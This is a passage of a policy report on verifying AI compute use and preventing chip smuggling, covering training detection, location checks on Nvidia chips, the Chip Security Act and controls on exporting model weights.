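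Most attempts at disguise failed here too. The best one varied the amount of work in each training step, and 13 percent of such runs escaped detection for a full day. In a small test, training this way took 93 percent more computing to reach the same result. If that held at large scale, a developer would need about 63,000 H100s instead of 32,500 to hide a 90-day run of 10²⁶ operations. But the power readings were simulated, and the researchers devised the simulated inference themselves. Real data centres run bulk inference that can have a rhythm similar to training, and some install batteries that smooth out the load. The method also doesn't cover training in which the chips aren't synchronised. This result is the least certain of these, but it could be the most useful to a landlord.

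### Checking what the customer declared

Identifying every possible kind of work is difficult. A provider can more easily ask the customer what it will run and look for departures from that. Heim and colleagues recommended this approach in 2024, with follow-up inquiries when the provider is unsure. Some of this requires no new technology. For example, if a customer says that its 8,000 chips serve a popular chatbot, but hardly any data leaves the building, the provider has good reason to ask more questions.

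Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a more exact version on one H200 running a small language model. He recorded the chip's current while it did only the declared work, inference and idling, and had a program flag any current that looked different, which required no examples of training. The program caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among the inference, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

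This method depends on the first recording. When Kimpson left idling out of it, the alarm was on for 99.97 percent of the time the chip was idle, so an inspector would have known something was wrong. Training hidden in the recording was much worse, because adding 18 short samples of it to the 340 that set the alarm level made the program miss one kind of hidden training entirely, without any sign of a fault. An inspector would have to supervise the recording and then test the alarm with known training, including some that closely resembled the declared work.

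A cloud customer also changes its software often, and each new kind of work would need another recording. An alarm shows only that the work was undeclared. It could be training or a weather simulation that the customer didn't think to declare.

Recognising that a customer is training a model would not help a provider apply the remote-access rule's exemption for recommender systems, because developers train those too. For now, the provider has to rely largely on the customer's declaration.

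### Splitting a job between providers

Suppose a developer divides a job of 10²⁶ operations equally among five providers. Each provider rents the developer about 6,500 H100s for 90 days and sees 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is 20 percent of the 10²⁶ threshold. If providers give warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, as Egan and Heim proposed, none of the five will give a warning.

Heim and Egan wanted providers to share information about customers approaching the threshold. They suggested a cryptographic technique called private set intersection, which lets companies find the names that appear on more than one of their lists without revealing the rest. To catch the five-way split, the lists would have to include customers well below the threshold, because each provider would see only 20 percent of it. If providers instead reported every customer above 10²⁵ operations to one office,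 the office would see the same customer five times and could add up the total. It would also see whether the rentals began and ended together.

The total would not prove that the customer had used all the computing to train one model, since a large company might have five unrelated projects of 2 × 10²⁵ operations each. But officials would know which customer to ask, which none of the five providers could have told them on its own. The reports would have to name the customer's ultimate parent company, or five subsidiaries would be counted as separate customers.

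Traffic records could show whether the five clusters were working together. A training run split across sites has to exchange results between them, though newer methods have made these exchanges less frequent. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives the example of INTELLECT-1, a model trained over the internet with one exchange every 38 minutes. A provider could look for such exchanges in the volume and destinations of the customer's traffic, but this would be difficult without the other providers' records, and the customer could disguise the pattern. Rahman and Tajdari add that pooled reports are only as accurate as each provider's classification. If the customer can pass off its training as inference at all five sites, the pooled reports will show no training.

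The remote-access rule is less vulnerable to this because its threshold is based on capacity. If the developer were Chinese, each of the five foreign data centres would provide it with about 103 million aggregate TPP, more than eight times the threshold, and each would need a licence. To stay below the threshold everywhere, the developer would have to spread the job over 43 unrelated data centres with 757 chips each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if methods of training across scattered sites keep improving, frontier training could become much harder to detect physically within a decade.

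### Why thresholds on training operations age

A rule that applies at 10²⁶ operations is based on the assumption that models below that level are less capable. That assumption weakens as developers find more efficient methods. If the operations needed for a given ability halved every year, for example, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2023 would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in 2026. About 4,100 H100s could do that training in 90 days, and the rule would not require the developer to report it.

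Developers also improve models after pre-training, the main training run. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeeded. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that some of this additional training improves performance significantly while using little computing. Reinforcement learning is also hard to classify, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which is inference, and update the weights in between. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier had trouble with a similar mixture, though here the customer may not be hiding anything. A rule has to specify whether the operations used to generate the attempts count as training.

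Some of a model's ability now comes from inference, because a model can often do better on a hard problem if it works on it for longer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold could match one above it by using more inference. Many techniques stop helping after a point, but a chart in the essay shows one system improving over a 10,000-fold increase in computing. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), existing thresholds count only training and attach no duties to inference. It also lists fine-tuning a smaller model, enlarging an existing one and reusing parts of others as ways to stay below a threshold. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, is another way.

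Lowering the threshold would help with efficiency gains but would also bring in many ordinary projects. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests adding a second, smaller threshold alongside 10²⁶. It would presumably need some further condition, such as heavy reinforcement learning, or it would just be a lower threshold. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests estimating capability from a weighted sum of the logarithms of the two kinds of computing:

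w₁ × log(training operations) + w₂ × log(inference operations)

Someone would have to choose the weights w₁ and w₂. A developer can also train a model with one provider and run it with another, so there might be no single provider that has the numbers for both.

BIS's capacity threshold largely avoids this problem because it covers training, reinforcement learning and inference equally, so a provider doesn't need to tell them apart. Over time it develops the opposite problem, catching ever smaller clusters. For a government that wants to know about dangerous models, that is easier to manage, because officials can raise the threshold if they receive too many harmless reports, but they can't recover reports that nobody had to file.

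### What encrypted computing hides and what it can prove

Some customers now use confidential computing, which prevents the provider from seeing their work. The hardware creates a protected area called a trusted execution environment and encrypts its memory with keys that the provider's software never has. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia's version extends this protection to AI chips. It encrypts the link between the processor and the AI chips and, on machines with several AI chips, the links between them. An administrator who copied the memory or intercepted this traffic would get only scrambled data.

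Encryption slows the customer's work only slightly. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown at under 7 percent for inference on a model with 8 billion parameters and close to zero for one with 70 billion. Any rule that relies on providers inspecting code or data could therefore fail with the customers who most want privacy. But encryption doesn't conceal how many chips a customer has reserved, for how long, how much power they draw or how much data enters and leaves the building. Calculations based on reservations still work, and a probe on the power cable should too.

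The same hardware can also prove to the provider what software a customer has loaded, through a process called attestation. When the protected area starts, the hardware measures the software loaded into it and signs the result with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A remote party can check the signature and compare the measurement with that of a known program. A customer could use this to show, without revealing its data, that it had loaded a particular inference program that cannot update weights, or that it was running only recommender software.

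Attestation can't show whether a customer is training a model or running one if the same software does both, because the software's measurement is the same in either case. Many developers use such general software. They would have to accept narrower programs for attestation to show the difference, and they may not want to. *PAL*M* (2026) tries to extend attestation to the data and the training process, so that a developer could prove selected facts about how it made a model. The paper cites TEE.fail, an attack that broke trusted execution environments with a device on the memory connection. The attack requires physical access to the machine, which a company running its own data centre has and an ordinary cloud customer doesn't, so the company's attestations deserve less trust.

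*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a less demanding check, done after the work is finished. The party doing the work saves its state at regular intervals and commits to a cryptographic fingerprint of each saved state. The other party then picks some of the intervals and recomputes them in a protected environment to see whether the results match. The check is meant for customers who don't trust their provider, but an inspector could use the same idea on a developer. If 1 percent of the intervals were false, checking 300 at random would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one.

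Recomputing a declared run doesn't rule out a second, undeclared one. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed a way to detect undeclared runs, and much of the later work on verifying training builds on it. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to prove how it had produced those weights, and inspectors could later take a chip and ask for the proof. If the developer had no record that led to the snapshot, the inspectors would know that the developer had left something out.

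Random inspection of this kind also weakens the advantage of splitting a job. Suppose every chip kept snapshots and inspectors examined one chip in a thousand. They would have a 53 percent chance of picking at least one chip from a job that used 758, and would almost certainly pick one from a job that used 32,500. Splitting those 32,500 chips among five providers would not change the odds if inspectors could visit all five. But inspectors can't sample chips they don't know about, so Shavit's plan also requires governments to track chips through the supply chain.

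## Whether anyone can tell where the chips are

Nobody can inspect a chip without knowing where it is, and several hundred thousand of Nvidia's best chips are probably in China without a US licence. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, so a B200 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the middle estimate, and more than half at the top of the range.

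### How researchers count smuggled chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, made its estimate in two ways. It first added up the chips reported in court papers and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then scaled it up to account for undiscovered smuggling.

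The estimate depends most on what share of the smuggling Epoch assumes investigators found. Suppose 200,000 of the reported H100-equivalents did reach China. If investigators had found 80 percent of the trade, the true total would be 250,000, but if they had found only 10 percent, it would be 2 million. Epoch allowed for anything from 10 to 80 percent and chose a middle value of 25 percent, based partly on how often authorities detect tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be much like chip smuggling.

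The second method starts with the dealers in China. Selling restricted chips is legal there, so some dealers talk to reporters. Epoch followed a study by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist at CNAS, which multiplied the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. It then added an allowance for chips that go straight to the user. This method gave a middle estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the first, and Epoch combined the two.

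Grunewald and Fist had themselves estimated that smugglers took 140,000 chips into China in 2024, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Converted to H100-equivalents, the figures compare as follows:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, extended by ChinaTalk | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
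| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) | 480,000 (189,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The main figures are medians, so the yearly figures don't add up exactly to the totals. Epoch's figures are higher partly because it thinks smugglers moved more of the newer chips. Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method, so the agreement between the two rows is only weak evidence that either is right.

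Two allegations account for about nine-tenths of Epoch's list of reported cases, and both were unproven when Epoch published it in April 2026. The larger is a US prosecution of people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, over Nvidia servers worth about $2.5 billion. According to the indictment, the servers went to a company that "did not have the capacity to store or use" so many, and brokers then sent most of them to China. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that the alleged scheme used falsified paperwork and dummy servers. Prosecutors explicitly claim that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025, but Epoch reads other passages of the indictment as implying a total of at least half of the $2.5 billion.

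The other large allegation concerns chips that Megaspeed imported but Nvidia's inspectors apparently did not find. Most of the remaining cases are far smaller. One, against a company called Hao Global, involved 1,776 H100s and ended in a plea deal.

Counts based only on documents are much lower. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, or 0.5% of the sum in the Supermicro case. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026. It says these figures almost certainly understate the trade, because they include only chips named in the documents.

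Documents often don't name the chips. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) describes Chinese buyers hiding them in large orders that cover many products and vendors. But procurement records can still reveal the buyers. Costello (2026) reviewed more than 3,800 Chinese military and government records for *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* and traced a network of 374 companies that supplied such buyers.

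A smuggled chip can sometimes be traced back to its first buyer. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips were in a Shanghai data centre. The server maker Gigabyte then confirmed that it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET. Gigabyte's own records were evidently good enough to identify the first buyer, but only after a journalist had found the servers. BIS's monthly reports would not have been enough to identify the buyer without serial numbers.

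### Timing a chip's reply

A government would rather learn that a chip has moved without anyone having to visit Shanghai. A check of the kind that Brass and Aarne proposed, which times the chip's reply to a message, has four steps:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back the signature.
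3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature against the public key on record for that chip. The number is new each time, so the owner can't replay an old answer.
4. The server works out the greatest distance the signal could have covered in that time.

The last step is a short calculation:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip could be in Kuala Lumpur or Jakarta but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away and from which a reply would take at least 26 milliseconds. A cautious inspector would use the speed of light in air, since part of the route might be a radio link. That raises the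 limit to 1,500 kilometres, which still rules out Shenzhen.

Cables don't run straight, and every router on the way adds some delay, so the chip is normally much closer than the maximum distance the reply time allows. An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply but can't make it seem nearer, so a quick reply is strong evidence that the chip is where it should be. A slow reply could come from a chip in Shenzhen or from one on a congested network in Johor, so an owner whose chip is in Johor has good reason to fix the network.

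The closer a data centre is to China, the more precise the check has to be. If a server in Singapore gets a reply in less than about 17 milliseconds, the chip cannot be in Shenzhen, even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in air. To show that a chip is in a data centre in northern Vietnam, 100 kilometres from the Chinese border, and not in China, a trusted server next door would need to get a reply by fibre in under one millisecond. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that this method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. A signal in fibre covers that distance and back in about a third of a millisecond, so even a small unexplained delay makes the result unreliable.

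Signing takes time too. If a chip needs 5 milliseconds to sign, a chip in the same building as the server could appear to be 500 kilometres away. The server can subtract the 5 milliseconds, but this is safe only if the chip can never sign faster. If it could sometimes sign in 2 milliseconds, its owner could use the 3 milliseconds saved to hide a move of 300 kilometres.

The check also depends on the secret key staying in the chip. If all the chips of one model shared a key, an owner could keep one in Singapore to respond to checks meant for thousands in China. Giving each chip its own key prevents this. But someone who extracted a chip's key could load it onto an ordinary computer in Singapore, which would then pass every check meant for that chip. Extracting a key is difficult and expensive, and would have to be repeated for each chip. Small dealers probably couldn't do it, though a Chinese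 state laboratory might.

Disconnecting the chip is much easier. A chip with no internet connection can't respond to the server, but it can still train a model alongside other disconnected chips. The lack of response might mean that the chip is in China, in a warehouse, broken or switched off for repairs. If 2 percent of 100,000 chips stopped responding each month for innocent reasons, officials would have 2,000 cases a month to check. They would do better to look for patterns, such as 400 chips from one buyer all disconnecting in the same week.

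A manufacturer could go further and design chips to stop working unless a trusted server regularly renewed their permission. Smugglers would have little use for chips that couldn't connect to the server. Nvidia opposes this. In August 2025 it said its chips don't have "kill switches" that would let someone disable them remotely without the user's consent, and that no law should require such switches, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). Customers have reason to agree, since a fault or an intruder in the permission system could shut down a whole data centre.

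None of this does much about chips Nvidia has already sold. A new check can work on an old chip only if the chip has a suitable key and its owner installs the software, which someone with smuggled H100s in Shenzhen won't do. Location checks therefore can't locate most of the hundreds of thousands of chips in Epoch's estimate, whatever Congress requires from now on.

### What Fleet Intelligence does

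Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the closest thing to a location check in commercial use, though Nvidia designed it mainly to keep data centres running well. Nvidia first described the software in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves. It also said that its chips contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings such as power draw and memory faults to a cloud service run by Nvidia, where the customer can see them on a dashboard. It can't change anything on the server. The agent's code is public, so customers can check what it does, but a dishonest customer could also use the code to write a program that imitates the agent.

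Attestation makes it harder to imitate a chip. The chip signs measurements of its built-in software and settings, and an Nvidia service checks them and returns a pass or a fail. According to Nvidia, this happens daily or whenever the customer asks. A pass shows that the measurements came from a genuine Nvidia chip with untampered software, so a customer can't report a chip that doesn't exist.

Attestation works only on Blackwell chips, such as the B200, and on the newer Vera Rubin generation. Fleet Intelligence can monitor the older Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, but can't attest them. Epoch estimates that about 83 percent of the chips smuggled in 2024 were Hoppers. To check a Hopper, an auditor would have to rely on a software agent running on the owner's machine, without a signature from the chip to confirm the agent's reports.

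Attestation also doesn't show where the chip is. According to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, Nvidia's software estimates this by measuring the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The article cites a Reuters report that the estimate is about as accurate as looking up the location of an internet address, which usually gives the right country but often the wrong city. That would be accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China if the customer isn't trying to deceive anyone.

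The dashboard has a second kind of location, which the customer enters by hand. NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide* explains how to create "Compute Zones" for a data centre, state or country and assign machines to them. A newly installed machine appears as "Unassigned" until someone assigns it to a zone. The customer can then download an inventory for each zone. If BIS received only that file, it would be relying on the customer's own account of where the machines were. An auditor would also need the measured delays and the attestation results for each chip.

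The auditor might also arrive after the data has been deleted. Fleet Intelligence keeps data for 365 days by default, and the customer can change the setting. The EAR generally require exporters to keep their records for five years. Any rule that requires the software should probably also require keeping its data for five years.

Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses Fleet Intelligence, according to Tom's Hardware, and it hasn't announced a direct feed to BIS. Its statement of 30 November 2026 describes the software as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products "for BIS audits". Based on that description, officials learn where the chips are only when they ask. They would get no alert if a chip's delay jumped from 3 milliseconds to 40 overnight, when the information would be most useful.

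The tool still covers only about 100,000 chips. Epoch estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were about 3 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 22 million. Even if all the chips the tool covers were B200s, they would make up around 1 percent of that total.

Coverage should grow, because Nvidia has been moving from encouraging enrolment to requiring it. It had already told cloud companies in Southeast Asia to enrol if they wanted to become official partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. The November requirement extends to all neoclouds outside the United States. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or which generations of chip it would cover.

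It can also miss smugglers because it covers only neoclouds, not universities or front companies that say they are buying servers for their own use. Nvidia could close this gap by requiring every foreign buyer above a certain size to run the software, but it would then have to persuade banks and government laboratories to send readings to an American company.

Dealers seem willing to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois server company with a base in Malaysia, called the new American rules "another hurdle" for honest customers who had already passed background checks, and worried about a slowdown. But he said his company would use the tool if promising to install it helped customers get approval.

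### Counting the machines

In-person inspection avoids the problems with signals and keys. An inspector can find a chip that is switched off or disconnected, and can count H100s as easily as B200s. Nvidia also inspects in person, and says it will keep checking customers' sites after shipment.

The result of an inspection depends on which chips the inspector counts. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, according to a Bloomberg report that Epoch relies on, while Nvidia had catalogued servers holding about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Jensen Huang has since said that Nvidia studied all of Megaspeed's deployments and "counted every one" of its chips. His statement could be consistent with the earlier figures if Nvidia counted every installed chip and the other 50,000 were somewhere else. Those chips might have been in storage or sold legally, and Epoch's model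 allows for the possibility that none were smuggled. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Comparing the count with the import records reveals the gap. A visit that confirms 86,000 working chips would reassure anyone who doesn't know there should be 136,000. The company that sold the chips has that figure, and customs may have it too, but a foreign landlord or a local inspector probably doesn't.

An inspector can detect a shortage this large by checking a small random sample. If 37 percent of the chips are missing (50,000 out of 136,000) and the inspector asks to see ten chips, picked at random by serial number from the sales records, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of them will be missing. The inspector must choose the serial numbers, because an operator would choose chips that are there.

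Inspectors need to do more than look at the outside of a server. In the Supermicro case, they allegedly saw rows of convincing dummies while the real servers went elsewhere. For Blackwell and later chips, an inspector could pick a server and have the operator switch it on and make its chips sign a random number on the spot, which an empty shell can't do. With older chips, the inspector would have to open the case or run a test program.

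Some visits have a purpose other than finding smuggling. Epoch describes a broker's $120 million order that was big enough to trigger a mandatory visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch lists the order's 2,400 chips as allegedly smuggled.

A physical check can also go out of date as soon as the inspector leaves. In 2024, BIS officials worried that boxed equipment at Megaspeed's Malaysian site might be moved after an inspection, and prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that genuine hardware was moved on after inspections. Chips also move for legitimate reasons. In April 2026, Megaspeed's Malaysian landlord ended its contract and gave 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough to power about 50,000 H100s before cooling, to another cloud company. A list of serial numbers made at that site in March would have been out of date by May.

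Signal timing and inspection therefore work better together. A timing check can run every hour and show that a connected chip probably hasn't been moved far. When a group of chips stops responding, an inspector can ask to see them by serial number, but only if the operator lets the inspector in.

### The Chip Security Act

Senator Cotton's Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. The bill changed a good deal between May 2025, when he introduced it, and December 2026, and it may require less than its supporters assume.

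*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Under that version, the Commerce Secretary must require covered chips to carry or come with a "chip security mechanism" when they are exported, reexported or transferred abroad. The mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. There are about four options, including checking location by signal delay and "periodic on-site audits or inventories" at the approved destination. Rehman reads the text as letting Commerce choose any one of them.

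If Commerce chose audits alone, no one would have to check a chip's location electronically. The mechanism has to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination, so a paper inventory that nobody tested might not satisfy the law. But the requirement applies only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. A chip company could cite those words to argue against anything more ambitious than what it already sells.

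Commerce would have up to one year to impose the requirement. If President Trump signed the bill at the end of December 2026, chips could leave the United States without meeting it until the end of December 2027. The bill also covers reexports and in-country transfers, so some of those chips would come under the requirement if their owners resold them abroad, though smugglers don't report their resales.

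Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, thinks this is far too slow. The May 2025 version had shorter deadlines, and Rehman assumes the chip industry got them extended. The law would not prevent Commerce from acting sooner, so Rehman wants people to press it to do so once the bill passes. Rehman also objects to the word "periodic", because regular inspections give an operator time to move things, and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as in nuclear inspections. This criticism is sound, and Commerce could address it in its regulations without changing the bill.

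An industry group that includes Nvidia had made the opposite complaint, that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible, according to the reporter Maggie Eastland. That was a reasonable warning about a check that must withstand a determined state, since the known tests of such systems give little evidence of how they would perform against one. But it has become hard to sustain as an objection to any tracking at all, because Nvidia now requires its foreign customers to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia also promoted the software as a "new piece of technology" in a statement after Huang's hearing on 3 December.

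The Chip Security Act's prospects improved sharply that autumn. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive led members of both parties to push for stricter controls in the annual defence bill. On 3 December, shortly before opening the hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the defence bill's final text. Eastland reports that negotiators had made only minimal changes to the Act.

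As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the final text, and both chambers still had to pass it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Chip Security Act will probably become law. Until the text is public, nobody outside the negotiations can be sure that the one-year deadline and the choice of mechanisms are still in it. Eastland describes the measure as requiring "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism", which suggests that at least the choice remains.

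### Paying people to talk

Smuggling on the scale of the Supermicro allegations requires people to falsify papers, set up dummy servers and drive trucks. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay such people to report it. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, sponsored the bill, which passed the Senate and went to the House.

Under the bill described in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, anyone who gave BIS original information that led to a successful case would receive between 10 and 30 percent of the fines collected. On a fine of $100 million, that is $10 million to $30 million, which might well tempt a warehouse manager in Malaysia. BIS would have 120 days to set up a secure website for reports. It would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the informant every 30 days. Employers could not sack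 or harass workers for making lawful reports.

The bill would pay informants out of fines, so a reward depends on BIS being able to collect a fine. That is easier with an American server maker than with a shell company in Hong Kong, which may have no assets by the time BIS finds it. The bill is therefore likely to bring in more information about American firms and their employees than about brokers further down the supply chain. American law also can't do much to protect an informant who lives in China.

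An informant can tell BIS things that no electronic check would show, such as who ordered the dummy servers and where the real ones went. Rounds's office says reports have identified at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with transactions above $100 million each. If that is right, hundreds of people must already know about them.

### When the chips haven't moved

A chip that responds on time from Johor may still be used by a company in Beijing. Fleet Intelligence reports how busy the chip is, but a busy chip looks much the same whoever is using it. To identify the user, BIS would have to match the list of machines to the operator's customer accounts.

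Renting chips abroad also becomes more attractive as smuggling gets harder. Epoch's estimates leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so if smuggling fell, the estimates could overstate how much computing power those companies had lost. The AI Overwatch Act, which Scott approved for the defence bill together with the Chip Security Act, now includes provisions to stop Chinese AI companies from remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Enforcing them would depend on the operators' checks on their customers.

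## Whether a transfer of model weights can be seen

A Chinese company that trains a model on rented chips in Malaysia can leave the chips there and, after several months of training, copy only the model weights to China. A location check could confirm that every chip was still in its rack even though the weights were already in Beijing.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 × 10¹² bits. The time needed to send it depends on the connection:

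time in seconds = bits in the file ÷ bits per second

At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed for a server in a data centre, the transfer takes about 13 minutes. At 100 megabits per second, which many homes have, it takes about 22 hours.

| Model | File size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters, 1 byte each | 70 GB | 93 minutes | 9 minutes | 56 seconds |
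| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 0.5 TB | 11 hours | 67 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 1 byte each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters, 2 bytes each | 2 TB | 44 hours | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |

These are minimum times, because real connections carry other traffic as well. A 1 TB file also fits on a portable drive, and network operators can't see a transfer made that way.

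### What the provider sees

If the customer encrypts its storage and traffic with its own keys, the cloud provider can see which account sent the data, when, how much, and to which internet address, but not what the data is. A terabyte of encrypted weights looks the same as a terabyte of encrypted film footage or hospital scans. The address may not identify the recipient, since it could belong to another cloud provider where the recipient has briefly rented a server.

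The provider usually has a record of how much data a customer sends out because it charges for it. If the price were 9 cents a gigabyte, sending the whole trillion-parameter model would add $90 to the bill. An alarm on every transfer of that size would go off constantly at a large provider, whose customers move backups and datasets all day.

If a file is not encrypted, the provider could compare its hash, a short fingerprint computed from its contents, with the hashes of known models. This works for an exact copy of a published model, but changing a single parameter changes the hash. The provider also has no hash for a secret model unless the developer supplies one.

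The provider can learn more when the customer runs the model. An H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a 1 TB model needs at least 13 of them, and in practice probably 16, or two standard servers. If a provider sees a customer load the same terabyte of data onto one group of 16 chips after another, it can reasonably guess that the customer is serving a model of about that size, but it can't tell whose model it is.

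The developer can set a much better alarm because it knows which servers hold the weights. Those servers should rarely send a terabyte anywhere except to a few addresses the developer has approved.

### Four ways for a model to get out

A developer may deliberately send its weights to another company's data centre or publish them, and a thief may copy them. A competitor may also use distillation, training its own model on the original model's answers without obtaining the weights.

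| Case | What moves | Who could notice | What record exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placement with a cloud partner or foreign data centre | The whole file, with the owner's consent | The developer and its partner | The contract, and storage and access logs at both firms |
| Theft | The whole file, at once or in pieces | The developer; the provider if the volume or destination is unusual | Access logs and traffic records, if the thief went through monitored systems |
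| Open publication | The whole file, to anyone who wants it | Everyone | The public page and the hosting site's download logs |
| Distillation | Questions and answers | The company running the model, or a cloud company reselling it | Account and payment details, and any stored questions and answers |

Placement of a model's weights with a cloud partner leaves the best records, but they are private. An American developer may want copies of its model in Ireland and Singapore so that customers there get quick answers. Both the developer and the cloud partner know about those copies. If the partner then makes another copy at a third site, the developer may not know unless it controls the encryption keys. A government learns of these copies only if a law requires the developer or the partner to report them, or if it already suspects something and asks for the logs.

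When model weights are published openly, officials can download the file themselves. The hosting site may have the internet addresses of the first people to download it, but they can pass on copies, and anyone can then run the model privately.

### The US control on weights

The United States briefly had a rule on where model weights could be placed. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, added model weights to the export control list as entry 4E091. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet some of the security requirements.

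BIS argued that a country unable to buy enough chips to train an advanced model could get around the chip controls by obtaining one that was already trained. Whoever held the weights could also remove the model's safeguards more easily. BIS thought a single diversion could do extreme harm, because the recipient might keep the model's full abilities permanently and could send copies anywhere.

The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, including any later fine-tuning. About 32,500 H100s can perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days. BIS excluded models below this threshold because their weights were already stored around the world and foreign developers had comparable models.

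The threshold could also rise. A closed model was exempt if it had taken fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, since nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download for free. In effect:

threshold = the larger of 10²⁶ and the operations needed to match the best published model

If matching the best published model took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ would no longer need a licence. Exporters could classify their own models, and the government's AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy would determine how capable the best published model was.

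Published weights were exempt whatever their size. BIS knew of no published model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at the time, and judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks for now. Small research groups could study published models for safety, and small companies had used them to build good translation tools. People could also train a published model further and keep the result secret without the control applying. The extra training could use up to 2 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher. In the example above, the allowance would be 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

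The control also covered weights trained abroad on controlled American chips. A French company that trained a large enough model in France on H100s would have had to follow American rules when sending the weights to Brazil.

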